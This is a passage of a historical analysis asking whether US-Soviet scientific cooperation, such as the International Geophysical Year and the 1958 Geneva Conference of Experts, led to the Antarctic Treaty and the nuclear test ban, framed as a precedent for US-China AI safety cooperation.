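# Did scientific cooperation between Cold War rivals lead to security agreements?

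## The question and how to test it

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from the late 1940s to 1991. For much of that time, each side had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, and scientists from the two countries also worked together. They studied Antarctica, fought smallpox, shared fusion research, docked spacecraft and, near the end, set up seismometers around each other's nuclear test sites. Over the same decades, their governments reached security agreements, which are treaties or formal understandings that limit weapons, military activity or the risk of war. Many were arms control agreements, which limit the number, type, testing or placement of weapons.

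Whether scientific cooperation helped produce Cold War security agreements matters today because people who want American and Chinese researchers to work together on AI safety often cite it as a precedent. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the Pugwash conferences, meetings of scientists from East and West that began in 1957, with influence on four sets of weapons agreements, and presents a recent series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists as a similar exchange. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* makes the weaker claim that joint research prepares the ground for coordination between governments but cannot replace it.

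Advocates say, roughly, that Cold War scientists met, found that they could work together, and took what they had learned home to people in power, after which trust grew and treaties followed. The diplomacy scholar Olga Krasnyak, in an essay on the US-Soviet exchanges, calls scientific and technical contacts "critical for enabling communication and dialogue" in the case of three major nuclear treaties. Lowenthal (2011), in *Science Diplomacy for Nuclear Security*, reports a Russian weapons scientist's view that the most valuable part of a joint experiment at the two countries' test sites was the long, sometimes heated discussion of errors afterward, because it raised confidence between the experts. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, give a first-hand account of scientists' work on disarmament in the 1980s and 1990s. They say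 scientists helped, but they credit the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with ending the Cold War and making the deep cuts in weapons possible.

The rival account is that causation ran the other way. Governments let scientists meet when relations were improving and lost interest when they worsened, so the exchanges reflected the state of relations and did not improve it. The treaties, at least, did follow changes in relations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* reports that the loss of an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union ended President Eisenhower's hopes of a test ban, that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 stopped the planned opening of talks on strategic weapons, and that the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 put an end to the treaty those talks had eventually produced. Scientists' meetings were affected too. William Perry, a former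 US secretary of defense, recalls in Lowenthal's report that Soviet experts kept to a Kremlin script through years of meetings in the 1980s, and that he first heard them disagree with one another only around 1987.

The rival account's other claim, that exchange ended with the thaws, is harder to defend. Krasnyak (2020) points out that exchanges under the two governments' general agreement of 1958 continued without a break until the Soviet Union dissolved, although particular programmes grew and shrank. Exchange that never stopped cannot have been merely a by-product of the thaws, but it also cannot explain on its own why arms control flourished around 1972 and stalled in the early 1980s. Krasnyak adds that the exchanges could not go ahead without supervision by diplomats, and so counts them as a tool of foreign policy. If that is right, it is hard to treat them as an independent influence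 on foreign policy.

### The agreements

Eight agreements make up the main record. The dates are those of signature, or of opening for signature.

- 1959, Antarctic Treaty: keeps military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica.
- 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT): bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.
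- 1972, Biological Weapons Convention (BWC): bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.
- 1972, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: held the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, which ruled out a nationwide shield.
- 1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: eliminated the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
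- 1991, Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I): cut both sides' long-range nuclear weapons.
- 1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT): bans all nuclear explosions. It has still not entered into force, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

Some of these agreements limited less than their names suggest. After 1963 testing moved underground, and according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, 54 percent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after the PTBT. The INF Treaty removed missiles but left their warheads intact. Von Hippel and his co-authors recall an American official telling the Senate that checking the destruction of warheads would have been too intrusive. Showing that scientists helped bring about a treaty is therefore not enough to show that they slowed the arms race.

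The trouble over warheads was verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement. A state can verify from a distance, with satellites or seismometers, or by on-site inspection, which means sending inspectors onto the other state's territory. Governments that fear spies dislike on-site inspection, and much of the history of the test bans concerns how far instruments could replace it.

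### Five ways in which cooperation and a treaty can be connected

When two rivals carry out a joint scientific project and sign a treaty at about the same time, there are at least five possible relations between the project and the treaty. Advocates tend to conflate several of them.

Cooperation may have supplied technical knowledge that the treaty needed. This is the narrowest claim and the easiest to check. If it is true, the negotiators relied on some particular method or measurement that came out of the joint work. Verification is the obvious place to look, and Lowenthal calls it perhaps the part of arms control most open to technical solutions. The evidence would have to show both that a treaty needed seismology and that the seismology came from the cooperation rather than from laboratories each government ran for itself.

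Another possibility is that cooperation carried ideas to leaders. The usual channel is Track II, unofficial meetings between experts from rival states, whose ideas may then reach their governments. (Track I is official diplomacy.) Political scientists explain this kind of influence through "epistemic communities". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to see adopted. Two physicists who agree on how a warhead works belong to the same epistemic community only if they also agree on whether missile defence makes war more likely and want governments to act on that belief.

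The mechanism starts when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and do not know what their country's interest is. They ask people who seem to understand the problem, and the answers shape what the officials come to want. These experts may all come from one country at first. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) traces the ideas behind the ABM Treaty to a community of American experts. In its account, Washington adopted their views as a basis for negotiation, and the views then spread to the Soviet Union.

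Haas acknowledges that experts have most influence where leaders don't already hold strong views. Earlier studies also found that informal links between officials of different governments faded once an issue became a matter of high politics, as nuclear weapons were from the start. If Haas is right, experts should have more influence over the obscure parts of a treaty, such as the counting rules or the design of a monitoring network, than over the decision to have a treaty at all.

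Advocates mention trust more than any other link between scientific cooperation and security agreements, but describe it least precisely. The idea draws on functionalism, an older theory founded by the political thinker David Mitrany, who published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. Functionalism holds that states which cannot agree about politics can still run practical things together, and that the habits and common interests that result will gradually spread into politics. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, shows that Mitrany had high hopes for private cooperation across borders and expected public institutions to adopt its practices. Critics have long thought this too hopeful. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, faults him for an overly rational view of how states behave, which ends up suggesting that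 experts can resolve political conflicts by discussion.

Rungius and Flink (2020), in *Romancing science for global solutions*, make a related criticism of the modern enthusiasm for "science diplomacy", a loose term that includes the use of scientific cooperation to improve relations between states. Scientists are supposed to be disinterested and open with one another. Rungius and Flink argue that advocates mistake this norm for a description of how scientists behave, and then expect governments to start behaving the same way. Real science also involves chauvinism and fierce competition. "Science can inform political disputes, but it cannot settle them," they write. They do accept that joint work between hostile countries can open channels of communication, which is a good part of the advocates' case.

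The Cold War cases can help to test two theories that make different predictions. If Mitrany's functionalism is right, the subject of the cooperation should hardly matter, so vaccinating children together should improve relations about as much as measuring explosions together. If Haas's theory of epistemic communities is right, contacts should matter mainly when the participants share a view of the weapons problem and can reach decision-makers. The test also has to separate trust between scientists from trust between governments. Two seismologists may come to trust each other completely while their defence ministers do not, and treaties include verification because the ministers distrust each other. A treaty with strict inspection is therefore poor evidence that trust had grown, and may instead show that the two sides found a way to agree without it.

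In the two remaining relations, cooperation does not cause the treaty. The first is a common cause, where a third factor produces both. The most likely one is a political opening, when leaders on both sides already want an agreement or better relations. Détente, the relaxation of US-Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979, was a long opening of this kind. A leader who wants to show goodwill will readily approve a joint research programme, since it costs little and gives away no weapons, and will approve arms talks for the same reason, though at greater risk. In the second relation, cooperation follows from the treaty or from the summit at which leaders signed it. Leaders need things to announce at summits, and science agreements are convenient for this.

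These relations can hold at the same time. A thaw may lead to a joint experiment, which may then settle a technical dispute that would otherwise have prevented the treaty. The thaw is then a common cause of the experiment and the treaty, but the scientists still made a difference. The useful question about each case is what the scientists added to what politics had already made possible.

### Four tests

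Haas describes demonstrating experts' influence as "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher has to identify the experts and their beliefs, trace what they did, and show their effect on decision makers at particular moments. The researcher also has to look for outcomes that the experts' influence ruled out, and for other explanations of what governments chose. This report applies four similar tests to each of the Cold War cases.

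The first thing to check is the order of events, because it is easy to check and cooperation that began after a treaty cannot have caused it. But showing that the cooperation came first proves very little. Suppose two hostile countries share a river. In January, one gets a new president who is short of money and eager to shrink the army. The other government is just as glad to save, and in the same week the two leaders approve a joint flood survey and talks on pulling their artillery back from both banks. Hydrologists begin the survey in March, and the governments agree to withdraw the artillery eighteen months later. The survey came first only because lending out a few hydrologists is quicker than negotiating the movement of guns, and the governments would have reached the agreement without it. When relations between rivals improve, small and harmless projects will often come before large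 agreements, so we would expect to see scientific projects followed by treaties even if the projects had no effect.

The test should also compare the start of scientific contacts with the date each government settled its position, where that can be established, rather than the date an agreement was signed. Moscow first proposed a separate ban on nuclear testing in 1955, eight years before the PTBT. Scientific contacts that began in 1958 could therefore have influenced the treaty's terms, but they did not introduce the idea of a ban.

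The test therefore depends on the record of decisions, such as minutes, instructions to negotiators and successive drafts. In the river example, a treaty whose withdrawal line came from the hydrologists' flood maps would be useful evidence. The best evidence is a change in a government's position that comes soon after contact with the experts and adopts their reasoning. Later recollections count for less. Von Hippel and his colleagues are good witnesses to who met whom and what they built, but participants cannot directly observe how much weight a leader gave to their work, and most would like to believe it was a lot. Leaders also cite scientists to defend choices they made for other reasons. A lack of written evidence is ambiguous too, particularly on the Soviet side, where advice could pass by word of mouth.

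The test that would settle most disagreements is what would probably have happened without the cooperation. Without the scientists there might have been no treaty, the same treaty some years later, or one with a narrower ban and weaker checks. Applying the test means looking for substitutes, such as official delegations that could have produced the same data or an adviser at home who could have made the same argument to the leader. Adler emphasizes the role of ideas in the ABM Treaty, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute gives a more practical explanation, that the American system did not work and the Senate was refusing to pay for it. If those problems would have been enough, the ideas explain less, though they may still explain why the two sides wrote their restraint into a treaty instead of each quietly dropping its plans.

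The last test is to look for similar cooperation that produced no treaty. Starting with the cooperation gives a fairer count than starting with a treaty and looking back for scientists, as advocates usually do, because some scientists were nearly always in contact with their foreign counterparts. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, describes a case from just before the Cold War, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over sharing scientific information as allies against Germany. The sharing began in 1940, when a British mission under Henry Tizard gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, a key component of radar, without asking for anything in return. But the agreements that followed led to quarrels over patents and over what each ally was entitled to know, plans for a three-way agreement failed, and by the end of the war officials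 were less willing to share than before. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, urged a free exchange of scientific information to reduce the danger from atomic weapons, but Washington chose secrecy. The Soviet government, already working on its own bomb, did not accept the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

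So cooperation can reduce goodwill as well as create it, a possibility the advocates overlook. The comparison is rough because the allies were pooling weapons research, which most Cold War exchange avoided. Programmes such as fusion research, which continued through years when arms control had stalled, are closer comparisons.

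## The International Geophysical Year and the Antarctic Treaty, 1957 to 1959

The Antarctic Treaty is the earliest of the eight agreements and the one to which science seems to have contributed most. The International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide programme of research on the Earth, its oceans and its atmosphere, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve of the participating countries had stations in or around Antarctica. Within a year of the programme's end, the same twelve had signed a treaty that banned military activity on the continent and kept it open to researchers. The usual view is that the IGY "led directly" to the treaty, as Issues in Science and Technology's *The International Geophysical Year* (2026) puts it.

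The dates fit the view that scientific cooperation during the IGY led to the Antarctic Treaty. But governments had been drafting agreements on Antarctica for almost a decade before the IGY opened, and the American officials who decided in early 1958 to negotiate were worried mainly about Soviet bases.

### The research programme and its truce

The idea for the International Geophysical Year came up at a dinner party in Maryland in April 1950. Lloyd Berkner, an American radio engineer, and Sydney Chapman, a British geophysicist, wanted a successor to the international polar years of 1882–83 and 1932–33, and Chapman noted that solar activity would peak in 1957–58. The International Council of Scientific Unions, the umbrella body for international scientific societies, took up the plan and widened it from the poles to the whole planet. Sixty-seven countries took part. *The Genesis of the International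 Geophysical Year* (Korsmo, 2007) gives the number of scientists as tens of thousands, while *Issues in Science and Technology* gives nearly 300,000, presumably because they differ on who counts as a scientist.

The Soviet Union did not belong to the council and took eighteen months to accept its 1953 invitation. At a planning meeting in Brussels in 1955, Soviet delegates presented a programme as comprehensive as the American one. The Americans responded by enlarging their plans for the Arctic and Antarctic. National interests had been present from the start. Berkner had been executive secretary of the board that coordinated American military research, and Korsmo found that the board's panels had looked into every IGY topic five to ten years earlier.

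NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, lists 55 Antarctic stations on its *International Geophysical Year* page, 36 on the continent and its ice shelves and 19 on islands. Britain had 15, Argentina 8, the Soviet Union 7 and the United States 6, plus one it shared with New Zealand.

Research stations in Antarctica were politically sensitive because a government's title to empty land depends largely on what it does there. Even a hut with a flag and a weather log was evidence for one country's title and against its rivals'. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed about three-quarters of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

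The planners agreed to leave territorial disputes aside. At the first Antarctic planning conference, held in Paris in 1955, the French chairman, Georges Laclavère, declared that political questions were not the meeting's concern, and the delegates resolved that their aims were exclusively scientific. Governments accepted what came to be called a gentlemen's agreement, under which they put aside their legal quarrels and let one another's scientists work wherever the programme required. Dodds (2010), in *The 1959 Antarctic Treaty*, calls this a bitter pill for Argentina and Australia. The Soviet stations stood in the Australian sector, and Australian newspapers had responded to the plans for them with headlines such as "Reds on the ice" and speculation about secret missile sites. Dodds thinks the truce was bearable partly because it committed the claimants for only eighteen months.

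### Ten years of earlier proposals

Before the truce, science helped sustain the dispute. Dodds describes a "science war" of the 1940s and 1950s in which Britain, Argentina and Chile each mapped and surveyed the Antarctic Peninsula so that it could boast of the best maps. American officials thought similarly. When the explorer Finn Ronne proposed a private expedition in 1953, the State Department judged that it would strengthen the basis for a future American claim, as Dobransky (2014) reports from declassified papers in *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*.

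The search for a settlement began in earnest in 1948. Marie Jacobsson, a lawyer at the Swedish foreign ministry, follows it draft by draft in a chapter of Berkman, Lang and colleagues' *Science Diplomacy* (2011). The United States first suggested a United Nations trusteeship, under which eight countries would govern the continent together, and then a condominium, meaning joint sovereignty without the United Nations. One purpose was to keep the Soviet Union out. The claimants did not want to pool what they regarded as their own land. Chile's negotiator, Julio Escudero, proposed a simpler arrangement in which everyone's legal position would stay as it was for five or ten years, and nothing anyone did in Antarctica during that time would count for or against a claim.

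By early 1950 the United States had rewritten its draft around Escudero's idea, adding freedom of research and the exchange of results in the area south of 60 degrees. Jacobsson traces most of the eventual treaty to these early drafts, and above all to Escudero, who signed it for Chile in 1959. However, none of the drafts directly proposed demilitarisation or included the Soviet Union.

Britain, Argentina and Chile took one small step towards military restraint by themselves, without any scientific programme prompting it. In January 1949 each declared that it saw no need to send warships below 60 degrees south that season, apart from customary movements, and they renewed the declaration in later years. It did not prevent a clash between Britain and Argentina at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula, in 1952.

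On 8 June 1950 the Soviet government told seven of the governments concerned that it would not recognise as legal any decision on Antarctica taken without it, on the ground that the Russian admiral Bellingshausen had discovered the continent in 1820. The Korean War broke out later that month. The United States and Chile kept exchanging drafts, but nothing came of them. In 1954 the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, considered announcing an American claim, but Eisenhower thought this premature. According to Dobransky, the policy he approved instead described Antarctica as having "only remote strategic significance" and sought an agreement among the United States and the "free world" claimants. In January 1956 the Council was still discussing a condominium, or joint sovereignty, with friendly countries (National Security Council 1956).

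In 1956 India, which was outside the group, asked the United Nations General Assembly to discuss Antarctica, chiefly because it feared nuclear tests there. The claimants objected, American officials suspected Soviet inspiration, and India withdrew the request by December. It tried again in July 1958, without success. Dodds argues that the episode caused diplomatic panic and reminded the governments already involved that others were taking an interest.

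### Washington decides to include the Soviet Union

Britain was the first Western government to act on the assumption that the Soviet Union could not be left out of an Antarctic settlement. It proposed talks with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and the four countries met in secret in October 1957. American officials resisted the British assumption for some months more, and their discussions are the best available evidence of why the treaty took the form it did.

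The IGY's truce did little to reassure American officials. In January 1958, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), the diplomat Robert Murphy warned that Moscow might announce claims based on its IGY work, which was supposed to have no political implications, and that Washington would not know what to claim in reply. In February, American intelligence agencies jointly predicted in the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) that the Soviets would stay after the IGY. The agencies had no evidence of current Soviet military interest in the continent, beyond the possible military value of the data, and thought a major Soviet interest was scientific. They expected that Moscow would probably attend a conference if the United States called one without first making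 a claim, but that it would want free access, a status equal to that of the claimants and, most likely, a rule of unanimity.

The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) record the decisive discussion, held on 6 March 1958. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to exclude the Soviet Union and claim territory as soon as possible. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he had first held the same view but had changed his mind. He said other countries would not support exclusion, and he saw no way to push the Soviets out except by force. He thought demilitarising the whole area would satisfy American aims. Everyone agreed, he said, that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for military purposes in the near future, but he worried about the next twenty years or more. When Admiral Burke, speaking for the Chiefs, objected that the Soviets could not be trusted, Eisenhower replied that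 if they established a base and stayed, only force would remove it.

Washington had changed its position, but its reasoning was about what it would take to evict Soviet bases and did not come from scientists. The director of the National Science Foundation attended this part of the meeting, but the minutes record no contribution from him and no argument from anyone based on the success of the IGY.

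Eisenhower made a different argument in public. His *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (1958) announced on 3 May that he had invited eleven countries, including the Soviet Union, to confer. He chose the countries doing IGY research in Antarctica and presented the proposal as a way to continue their cooperation after the programme ended on 31 December. This reason may have been sincere, and it was also a tactful way to explain inviting the Soviet Union.

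### The negotiation and the treaty

About sixty secret preparatory meetings followed in Washington over the next year and a half. The ambassador Oscar Pinochet de la Barra later recalled disagreement over whether to suspend territorial claims, whether to allow observers, how long a treaty should last and even whether to guarantee freedom of science, which the IGY had supposedly settled. The formal conference opened on 15 October 1959. Argentina, Australia, Chile and France were the most stubborn about sovereignty, and at times delegates threatened to walk out. Britain wanted to spend less on the region and had considered leaving it. The twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December.

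*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) has fourteen articles. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It allows military personnel and equipment in support of research, which was important because the US Navy did much of the work of supplying American stations. Article II provides that freedom of investigation and cooperation shall continue "as applied during the International Geophysical Year". Under Article III, the parties are to exchange plans, scientists and results as far as practicable.

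Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. According to Russian accounts relayed by the historian of science Aant Elzinga in Berkman and colleagues, Soviet negotiators insisted on the ban against governments that wanted to allow non-military explosions with prior warning. Elzinga regrets that so little is known about the Soviet side. The article also provides that if all the treaty's leading members joined a wider agreement on nuclear explosions, its rules would apply in Antarctica too. American, British and Soviet diplomats were then discussing such an agreement in Geneva.

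Article IV, on territory, made the rest of the treaty possible. Under its first paragraph, a claimant gives up nothing by signing, a country with grounds for a future claim keeps them, and a country that rejects all claims does not accept any. The second paragraph bars new or enlarged claims while the treaty is in force and provides that nothing done in that time can support or undermine a claim. Without that provision, twenty years of Soviet occupation of a station in the Australian sector might strengthen a Soviet case for owning the site, and Australia might weaken its own case by failing to protest. Because of it, the occupation gives neither government a legal reason for concern. Vladimir Golitsyn, a judge of the international tribunal on the law of the sea, points out in the same volume that the claims themselves are not frozen, although people often say they are, because the parties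 froze only the settlement of the dispute and kept their views on it.

Article VII lets each of the twelve original parties appoint observers, who have complete freedom of access at any time to every part of Antarctica, including all stations and equipment, and to ships and aircraft where they load or unload. These parties may also inspect any area from the air. Every party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it brings. Countries that join later can inspect and vote only while they carry out substantial research in Antarctica.

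The Soviet Union's acceptance of unrestricted on-site inspection, which the United States had pressed for, was remarkable in 1959, but Moscow gave up less than it might seem. It had made no claim in Antarctica, so the inspectors would not enter Soviet territory, and they would find weather instruments and ice drills. A government could agree to that and still keep foreigners away from its missile factories and test sites.

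The treaty needed ratification by all twelve signatories. Britain ratified first, in May 1960, and the two superpowers did so later that year. Argentina, Australia and Chile did not ratify until 23 June 1961, when all three deposited their ratifications and the treaty entered into force. The Argentine government had struggled to persuade opponents that it was not giving away national territory.

### What the research year added

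Elzinga rejects both the naive account of the treaty, in which cooperation succeeded because everyone put politics aside, and the cynical one, in which politics explains everything. The evidence supports him, though it counts more heavily against the naive account. Escudero had proposed suspending claims two years before Berkner and Chapman's dinner, so the treaty's central legal idea came from a diplomat, not from the IGY.

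Antarctica's low military value was also a large part of why the two sides reached agreement. Beck, in *Fifty years on*, writes of its "negative strategic utility". Neither side much wanted to use the continent, and each wanted to deny it to the other, so each could easily give up military use if its rival did too. Beck quotes John Heap, who handled polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, as saying that a "fear of chaos" over territorial claims was a principal motive and that the negotiators were not acting out of altruism. An American official wrote in July 1959 that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

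A thaw in East-West relations also contributed. The Soviet delegate, Vasili Kuznetsov, attributed the conference's success to favourable conditions, meaning both the IGY's cooperative framework and the improved relations. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had visited the United States in September 1959. Beck thinks it fortunate that the signing came five months before the U-2 affair. The thaw explains well why the conference ended in agreement, but it explains less about why the conference was held, since Eisenhower had sent his invitations sixteen months before Khrushchev's visit.

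The IGY's largest contribution was to bring the Soviets to the continent. They had hunted whales in Antarctic waters since 1946 and had asserted their rights on paper in 1950, but they began exploring and building on land only in late 1955, in preparation for the IGY. Australia could not refuse them. It hastily issued an "invitation" when it learned of their plans, but CIA analysts noted that the Soviets ignored it. From then on, a settlement among friendly governments, which the United States had sought since 1948, could no longer work. The IGY therefore helped to produce the treaty partly by creating the problem that the treaty solved. This connection is not among the five relations described earlier, and advocates of scientific cooperation seldom mention it.

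The IGY also provided a working model. For eighteen months the twelve countries had shared Antarctica without serious incident, though they had not settled who owned it. Negotiators could refer in Article II to scientific freedom and cooperation "as applied during" the IGY instead of defining them. The IGY also supplied the list of participants, which might otherwise have caused a long quarrel, and its closing date made an agreement urgent. This is some support for Mitrany's functionalism, the theory that practical cooperation spreads into politics, since scientists' habits did become rules between states. However, the effect did not spread beyond Antarctica. The American discussions show little sign that the IGY had made officials trust Moscow, and the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, urged them not to seek any agreement they could not enforce.

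What would have happened without the IGY is uncertain. CIA analysts saw the Soviet effort as part of a long-established research programme, which might have reached Antarctica without it. Dodds, who read the papers of British, Australian and New Zealand officials, found that they seriously considered the possibility of no treaty. Most likely, the Western countries would have agreed to a standstill on claims some years later, without the Soviet Union and without a ban on military activity that bound both superpowers. If so, the IGY substantially affected who signed and when, and helped to determine the terms.

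### The same programme in space and in the Arctic

The IGY also put the first satellites into orbit, but cooperation on them went much worse. In 1954 its planners approved an American-sponsored proposal to launch satellites while the Soviet delegates listened in silence. At the Brussels meeting, the Soviet representative on rockets observed the discussion and appeared to speak no English, but at an embassy reception he answered an American's greeting in perfect English and then walked away. Korsmo reports that the two countries agreed in Barcelona in 1956 to use compatible radio tracking equipment. Soviet secrecy limited cooperation to little more than that. The IGY's working group on rockets and satellites was meeting in Washington when Sputnik went up in October 1957, and the news shocked its Western members.

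Space differed from Antarctica because the rockets that launched satellites were also weapons. Khrushchev approved the Soviet satellite only after assurances that it would not take attention or resources from its launcher, the R-7 intercontinental missile. At the National Security Council meeting that adopted the Antarctic policy, the physicist Herbert York said that the first American space vehicles would be Jupiter and Thor missiles with extra stages, followed by the longer-range Atlas or Titan. Limiting these rockets would have meant limiting the weapons both governments wanted most. The Outer Space Treaty, which bars nuclear weapons from orbit, was not signed until 1967, and it did not limit the missiles.

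The Arctic is an even closer comparison. IGY scientists also worked there, on similar ice with similar instruments, and the Soviet Union and the United States both expanded their research. But the shortest line of attack between the two countries crossed the Arctic, and their navies expected to fight at its edges. Governments did not demilitarise the region in 1959 and have not done so since.

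## The Geneva experts and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

While twelve governments negotiated over Antarctica, American, British and Soviet diplomats were in Geneva discussing a ban on nuclear tests. They worked from a report that scientists from both blocs had written together in the summer of 1958. Few Cold War negotiations began so clearly with joint scientific work, but the test ban is weaker evidence for the value of cooperation than that start suggests. The scientists' agreement broke down within months, and the treaty of 1963 did not cover the tests they had found hardest to detect.

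### A political question for scientists

Demand for a ban came from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. In 1954 the American test Bravo, which had the force of fifteen million tons of TNT, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Protest spread around the world. By the mid-1950s both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed over whether a system of controls had to be working before testing stopped, as the United States wanted, or could come afterward, as the Soviet Union wanted.

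Eisenhower proposed that experts settle how to monitor a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev at first refused, arguing that ending tests was a political matter, not a scientific one. He was in a strong position, since the Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests and announced a halt to testing as the Americans were about to begin their own series. He accepted in May 1958, but Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, found that the two governments understood the meeting differently. The Soviet government saw it as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the American government thought it would establish whether a treaty was feasible.

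The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. Governments chose the delegates, so this was not Track II diplomacy. The American physicist James Fisk led the Western side. One of his colleagues opposed a test ban and another moderately favoured it. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

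### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The experts had little trouble finding ways to detect most kinds of test. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave and a radio signal, and aircraft can collect its debris. Sound from an explosion in the ocean can travel 10,000 kilometres. But a bomb that goes off deep underground may release no debris, and then the only sign of it at a distance is the shaking of the ground.

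The first shaking to reach a distant station is the P-wave, a pulse of pressure that travels through rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which compresses the rock in some directions and stretches it in others, so the ground should first move up at some stations and down at others. If even one station clearly records a first movement down, the event was an earthquake.

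The method works badly for small events because the ground is never still. The United States had carried out only one fully contained underground test, Rainier, in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. A station in Alaska, 3,700 kilometres away, recorded it, but Richards and Zavales found that the trace also contained numerous other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. When the first movement is lost in such noise, no one can tell whether it went up or down. If only a few stations get a clear signal, they may all lie where an earthquake would also push the ground up. Seismologists in 1958 could therefore prove that some events were earthquakes, but not that any event was an explosion.

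The size of the monitoring network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The experts agreed that at least five stations should clearly record the first movement from each event. Two young American physicists calculated that this would take some 650 stations worldwide for one-kiloton explosions. Fedorov had proposed 100 to 110, with help from existing earthquake stations. The Western delegates would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because anyone could swap a few wires in a seismometer to make it record an upward movement as a downward one.

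William Penney, the head of the British team, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, designed for a threshold of five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network would identify 90 percent of the earthquakes at or above that size. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the 20 to 100 events a year that remained unexplained. The experts agreed, and their conclusions appeared in the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958).

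Herbert Scoville of the CIA, who took part in the talks, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet delegates gave way on three sensitive points: foreign observers on sampling flights over Soviet territory, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country with 30 or more staff each, and the principle of inspection. They delayed for weeks on the flights, apparently awaiting instructions from home. Many of the American delegates had come to Geneva suspecting that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. Scoville wrote that every Western delegate he spoke to about this changed his mind, partly because the Soviets had kept pressing for a network sensitive to one-kiloton explosions.

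This is one of the Cold War's best examples of growing trust between experts, and it soon had a political effect. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same, and to open treaty talks on 31 October. Burr and Montford (2003) judge in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the report was positive enough to make this decision easier. They publish the American record of a 13 August meeting at which Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, argued for taking a chance on a halt because the Geneva talks had achieved something new in disarmament. Diplomatic pressure also influenced the decision. The Soviet announcement had made the United States look like the obstacle to peace, and Dulles had been warning since April that continued testing would isolate the country. All three governments rushed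 to complete final tests in September and October, and the halt that followed lasted almost three years.

### How the agreement came apart

Some of those last American tests, a series called Hardtack II, were underground, and their signals suggested that monitoring would be harder than Rainier had indicated. The seismologists concluded that unusually large readings from the best stations near Rainier had led them to overestimate its signal, and they revised its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic signal, and each whole unit means a tenfold increase in amplitude. Even this small revision mattered, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If a bomb of a given yield produces a weaker signal than people had thought, it could be mistaken for many more earthquakes.

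In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart, Tsarapkin, that the network the experts had designed would work only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, soon told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, rather than 20 to 100. Dulles admitted privately that the Soviets would see this as a breach of faith.

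Albert Latter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then developed what Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, called the theory of the big hole. Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban, had suggested it. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes and permanently shifts the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls. The pressure is then low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might pass for a one-kiloton explosion.

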